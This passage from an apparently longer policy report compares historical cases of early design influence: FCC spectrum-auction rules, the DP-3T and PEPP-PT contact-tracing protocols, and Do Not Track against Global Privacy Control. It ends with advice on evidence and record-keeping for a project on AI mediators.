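The FCC later made bidders choose from nine preset increases, which left little room for codes, but bidders could still retaliate without codes, as they had in 14 of the 37 bouts. Hiding information about who is bidding is a stronger remedy. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* reports that the FCC proposed this for a 2006 sale but published the information after all because the auction had met certain easy conditions. The campaign group Public Knowledge reported studies alleging that established companies still used signals in that sale. In a large auction in 2008, the FCC kept bidders' identities secret until the end.

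The designers could have foreseen the general danger. McAfee and McMillan (1996) write in *Analyzing the Airwaves Auction* that theory helped to answer the question of how much bidders should know about their rivals. The codes were harder to predict. The Caltech experiments, as Stanford's news release describes them, measured whether the right bidders won. They did not test what companies would do with months to experiment and millions of dollars at stake.

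A mock price-fixing exercise before launch would narrow this gap for an AI mediator, but the builder should still expect to miss something. The FCC could respond because it kept holding new auctions and could change the rules each time. Collingridge recommended this kind of correctable decision, although the FCC could not take back the licences it had already sold cheaply.

### Contact-tracing apps

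In spring 2020, governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Two European groups offered rival designs, the centralised Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (PEPP-PT) and Decentralised Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (DP-3T).

In both designs, each phone broadcasts random, frequently changing codes over Bluetooth, and nearby phones store the codes they receive. When somebody tests positive under PEPP-PT, their phone uploads the codes it has received, and a central server works out whom to warn. Under DP-3T, their phone uploads only the information needed to identify the codes it broadcast, and every other phone downloads this information and checks it against the codes it has stored.

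The DP-3T server therefore never receives information about who met whom. WordDisk's *Decentralized Privacy Preserving Proximity Tracing* calls this a major benefit for privacy and notes that the design requires more computing on each phone. The design also gives health officials less information about how the disease is spreading.

Apple and Google announced on 10 April that they would build support for decentralised apps into their phones. Apple did not let other apps use Bluetooth freely in the background, so a centralised app would have had to stay open on an unlocked iPhone (Silicon Republic, *Apple’s refusal to budge sees Germany favour decentralised contact tracing*, 2020), and few people would carry their phones around like that.

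Germany still supported PEPP-PT on Friday 24 April but dropped it two days later. A senior government source, whom 9to5Mac quotes from a Reuters report, said there was no alternative once Apple had refused to change its settings. There was other pressure too. Reuters' *Germany flips on smartphone contact tracing, backs Apple and Google* reports that PEPP-PT was already losing partners, who criticised its methods and said it was slow to open its work to scrutiny.

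Switzerland had chosen DP-3T a few days before Germany changed course, and most other European countries were planning to use Apple and Google's system. Britain and France still pursued centralised apps. Britain tested its app on the Isle of Wight in May and found that it detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. The British government switched to Apple and Google's system in June, while France kept its centralised app.

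The influence of Apple and Google on governments is therefore well documented, but it is much less clear whether the DP-3T researchers influenced the companies. The researchers published their design about a week before the companies' announcement, and the two designs are similar. But the companies may well have started work before then, and other researchers were proposing decentralised designs at about the same time. A joint statement on contact tracing, which Opderbeck dates to 19 April, came too late to influence the announcement, although it could have influenced Germany.

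Apple and Google would probably have chosen a decentralised design anyway. Apple already restricted background Bluetooth and advertised its phones as private. A centralised system would also have helped governments around the world, including repressive ones, record who met whom. The DP-3T researchers may still have made the companies' work faster or better, and they gave governments an independent reason to accept it. No public record shows whether DP-3T changed Apple and Google's decision, so the claim that it did fails the records test even though it may be true.

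### What the app in England and Wales achieved

Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated the effect of the National Health Service's decentralised app in a 2021 paper in *Nature*. The app came out in England and Wales in September 2020. About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly, and it had sent about 1.7 million warnings by the end of the year. About 6% of the people it warned later developed symptoms and tested positive, roughly the same share as among contacts traced by human contact tracers.

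The researchers estimated the number of cases prevented in two ways. They modelled how many infected people received warnings and how many of those stayed at home, which gave 284,000 cases (range 108,000–450,000). They also compared neighbouring areas where different shares of people used the app, which gave 594,000 (range 317,000–914,000). The second estimate may be too high if people who install such apps are also more careful in other ways, though the researchers tried to match similar areas.

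These figures compare the app with no app, so they don't show how many of the same cases a centralised app might have prevented. The Isle of Wight test doesn't show this either. The centralised app missed iPhones mainly because of Apple's restrictions, and if Apple had allowed both designs to run in the background, they might have found similar numbers of contacts.

The result also depended on things protocol designers didn't control, such as how many people used the app. If 28% of people use an app and meet each other at random, both people have it in about 8% of meetings (0.28²). Doubling the number of users would raise this to about 31%, which could easily matter more than the choice of protocol. A better reputation for privacy may have persuaded more people to install the app, but Wymant and colleagues' estimates don't show how many.

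So even if the DP-3T researchers changed the design, they can't take credit for preventing the 284,000 cases. They have a stronger claim to the privacy benefit, which follows directly from the design. That benefit lasted as long as the apps did, and the app in England and Wales closed in April 2023.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a browser setting that signaled to every website that the user did not want to be tracked. Ten consumer groups proposed an early version in 2007. Firefox added the signal in January 2011, Internet Explorer and Safari followed within about three months, and Chrome added it in November 2012, according to LWN.

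Sending the signal was easy, but nobody had agreed what a website should do when it received one. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, began meeting in September 2011 to settle the question. Advertisers wanted to keep detailed records of the pages people visited so that they could detect fraud and prove that advertisements had appeared. One industry representative argued that accounting law required companies to keep some records for up to seven years. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013) recounts that consumer groups doubted a standard with such exceptions would reduce tracking much.

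In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected a proposal from the Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade body. Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) explains that the proposal would have limited companies' ability to keep exact web addresses but let them continue collecting people's presumed interests. The alliance left the talks that autumn, calling the group "a forum that has failed," according to Consumer Watchdog. In a vote of members around the same time, nearly half of the 43 who responded had no confidence in the process. The group continued until January 2019, when Jia (2019) announced that it was closing because "adoption has not proceeded."

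California did pass a law about the signal, but the law only required websites to disclose how they responded to it. A website could comply by stating that it ignored the signal.

Global Privacy Control appeared in October 2020. It also adds a short signal to each request for a web page, so the technology is very similar. The main difference is legal. California's privacy law already gave people the right to stop a business from selling their data, and its rules required businesses to respect a "global privacy control" sent by a browser. The current rules require businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request to opt out.

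California has enforced its requirement to honour opt-out signals against companies from Sephora in 2022 to Disney in 2026, according to *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026). *Show Me That You've Opted Me Out* (Pringle, 2026) reports that 11 states require businesses to honour these signals.

Compliance is still poor. A March 2026 audit by webXray found that 55% of popular websites in California set advertising cookies despite the signal, according to TechRadar's *Big Tech faces potential $5.8 billion liability for ignoring privacy opt-outs* (2026). A cookie doesn't prove that a website sold anyone's data, but regulators have also found that businesses ignore the signal. In November 2026 California's privacy agency voted to advance stricter rules, according to Hunton's *CalPrivacy Proposes Amendments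 to Strengthen Opt-Out Preference Signal Compliance* (2026). Still, the signal seems to have some effect. Zimmeck and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which turning it on initially reduced hard-to-remove tracking cookies by 30% on average.

### Whether timing or enforcement decided it

Do Not Track reached browsers almost ten years before Global Privacy Control but did worse, so being early was not enough. Its supporters could reply that they were early only in writing a standard, since many companies already depended on tracking. But those companies were even more established in 2020, when Global Privacy Control came out.

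Enforcement is the more convincing explanation. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, quotes Arvind Narayanan, a researcher who took part in the W3C talks. He thought Do Not Track could have succeeded only if the advertising industry would have been worse off without an agreement than with one. California created that kind of pressure by making it illegal to ignore the signal.

However, California also supplied a definition. The W3C group spent years arguing about what "tracking" meant, while Global Privacy Control could refer to a legal right to stop the sale or sharing of data. Either the definition or the threat of fines might explain the difference. Researchers could partly separate these two explanations by visiting the same websites from Texas, which requires businesses to honour the signal, and from a state that doesn't. If the websites responded equally well in both, fines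 would be a less convincing explanation, although a company may find it easier to apply one policy everywhere.

Use of the signal is also about to rise. So far, only Firefox and a few privacy-focused browsers have offered it, according to TrueVault's *New CA Law Mandates Support for Opt-Out Signals*. California will require all browsers to offer it from 1 January 2027, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *California's Opt Me Out Act (AB 566) Is Coming* (2026). The advertisers made their 2013 proposal in response to the growing number of people using Do Not Track, so companies may find a signal easiest to tolerate while few people send it. If companies still honour Global Privacy Control when many more people use it, the case for enforcement will be much stronger.

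Timing did matter in one respect, because the developers of Global Privacy Control had a simple signal ready soon after California wrote its rules. A foundation that supports sealed records could similarly prepare a format before a law requires one. But if companies refuse to adopt the format voluntarily, the foundation should spend more of its money on getting the law passed.

### Comparing the cases

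| Test | Spectrum auctions | DP-3T's influence on Apple and Google | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a rival viable? | Yes: the FCC's original plan | Yes: a centralised system, if Apple had allowed it | Yes: websites could ignore the signal | Yes: opting out one website at a time |
| Did the effort come before the choice? | Yes | Possibly, by about a week | Before any standard, but after tracking had become a large business | Yes for the format, but California had already decided that websites must obey a signal |
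| Do records link them? | Strongly: public comments and Kwerel's account | Weakly: mostly dates and resemblance | They show why the talks failed | Strongly: rules and enforcement cases |
| Did the effect last? | Over 30 years, with revised rules | Until the apps closed | The signal survives in Chrome, with little effect | Six years so far, with wider use likely |
| Who could impose a design? | The FCC | Apple and Google | Nobody | California's regulators |

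The last row may matter most for AI coordination. Where a design succeeded, one or two organisations could impose it on everyone else. This is another reason for a project on AI mediators to start with a large buyer or a regulator.

These cases are a biased sample, because efforts that changed nothing are usually not written about in books or recognized with prizes. The spectrum auctions are famous because they succeeded, and people remember Do Not Track partly because a more successful signal followed it.

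The resulting bias can be large. Suppose 10 of 100 early efforts made a lasting difference, and historians wrote about 80% of those but only 10% of the others. Readers would find 8 successes and 9 failures, and would conclude that early engagement works 47% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. To get a better estimate, a researcher could first list every working group that the W3C started in a particular year, without looking at any results, and then count how many produced a standard that websites follow.

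The cases therefore show that early effort can affect a design, but not how often it does. They are most useful as a guide to what can go wrong when judging an effort afterwards.

### What a project should record from the start

A single dated document explaining when and why Apple and Google chose a decentralised design could settle most of the argument about DP-3T's influence. Such evidence is cheap to collect at the time and very hard to reconstruct later. A project on AI coordination should keep at least the following:

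- Forecasts made before the work starts. Several people with no stake in the project should estimate how likely each design is to become standard without it, and by when.
- Evidence that the rivals are viable, such as a working prototype or a paying customer.
- The name of whoever will make each decision and the date by which they expect to make it.
- Every draft, with a note of what changed after each comment. Soon after a decision, someone outside the project should ask the decision-maker what they had planned before they heard from it.
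- Other groups' similar proposals, with dates. Project staff have little reason to look for these, so a funder should ask for them explicitly.
- Checks after one, three and five years. For sealed records, the check should establish whether companies leave the feature switched on and whether an authority has managed to use a record. It should also look for harm to outsiders.

If decision-makers don't want the project to publish their explanations immediately, it can deposit the explanations with a lawyer and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of them in the meantime.

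A project can also create its own comparison group. Suppose a funder finds 20 companies that make mediators, picks 10 at random and offers them free engineering help to add sealed records. A year later, 6 of those 10 have the feature, and so do 2 of the other 10. This is weak evidence that the offer worked, because a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 17% of the time if the offer had no effect. With 40 companies and the same proportions, the figure would be about 2%. The comparison would understate the effect if companies without the offer copied those that had it, so the funder should ask each company with the feature where it got the idea.

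Finally, outsiders need data to find harms that the project missed. Cramton and Schwartz could search for signals because the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name, but bidders could see the same information during the auction. The operator of an AI mediator could give approved researchers its records after a delay of, say, a year, when they would be much less useful to a cartel.
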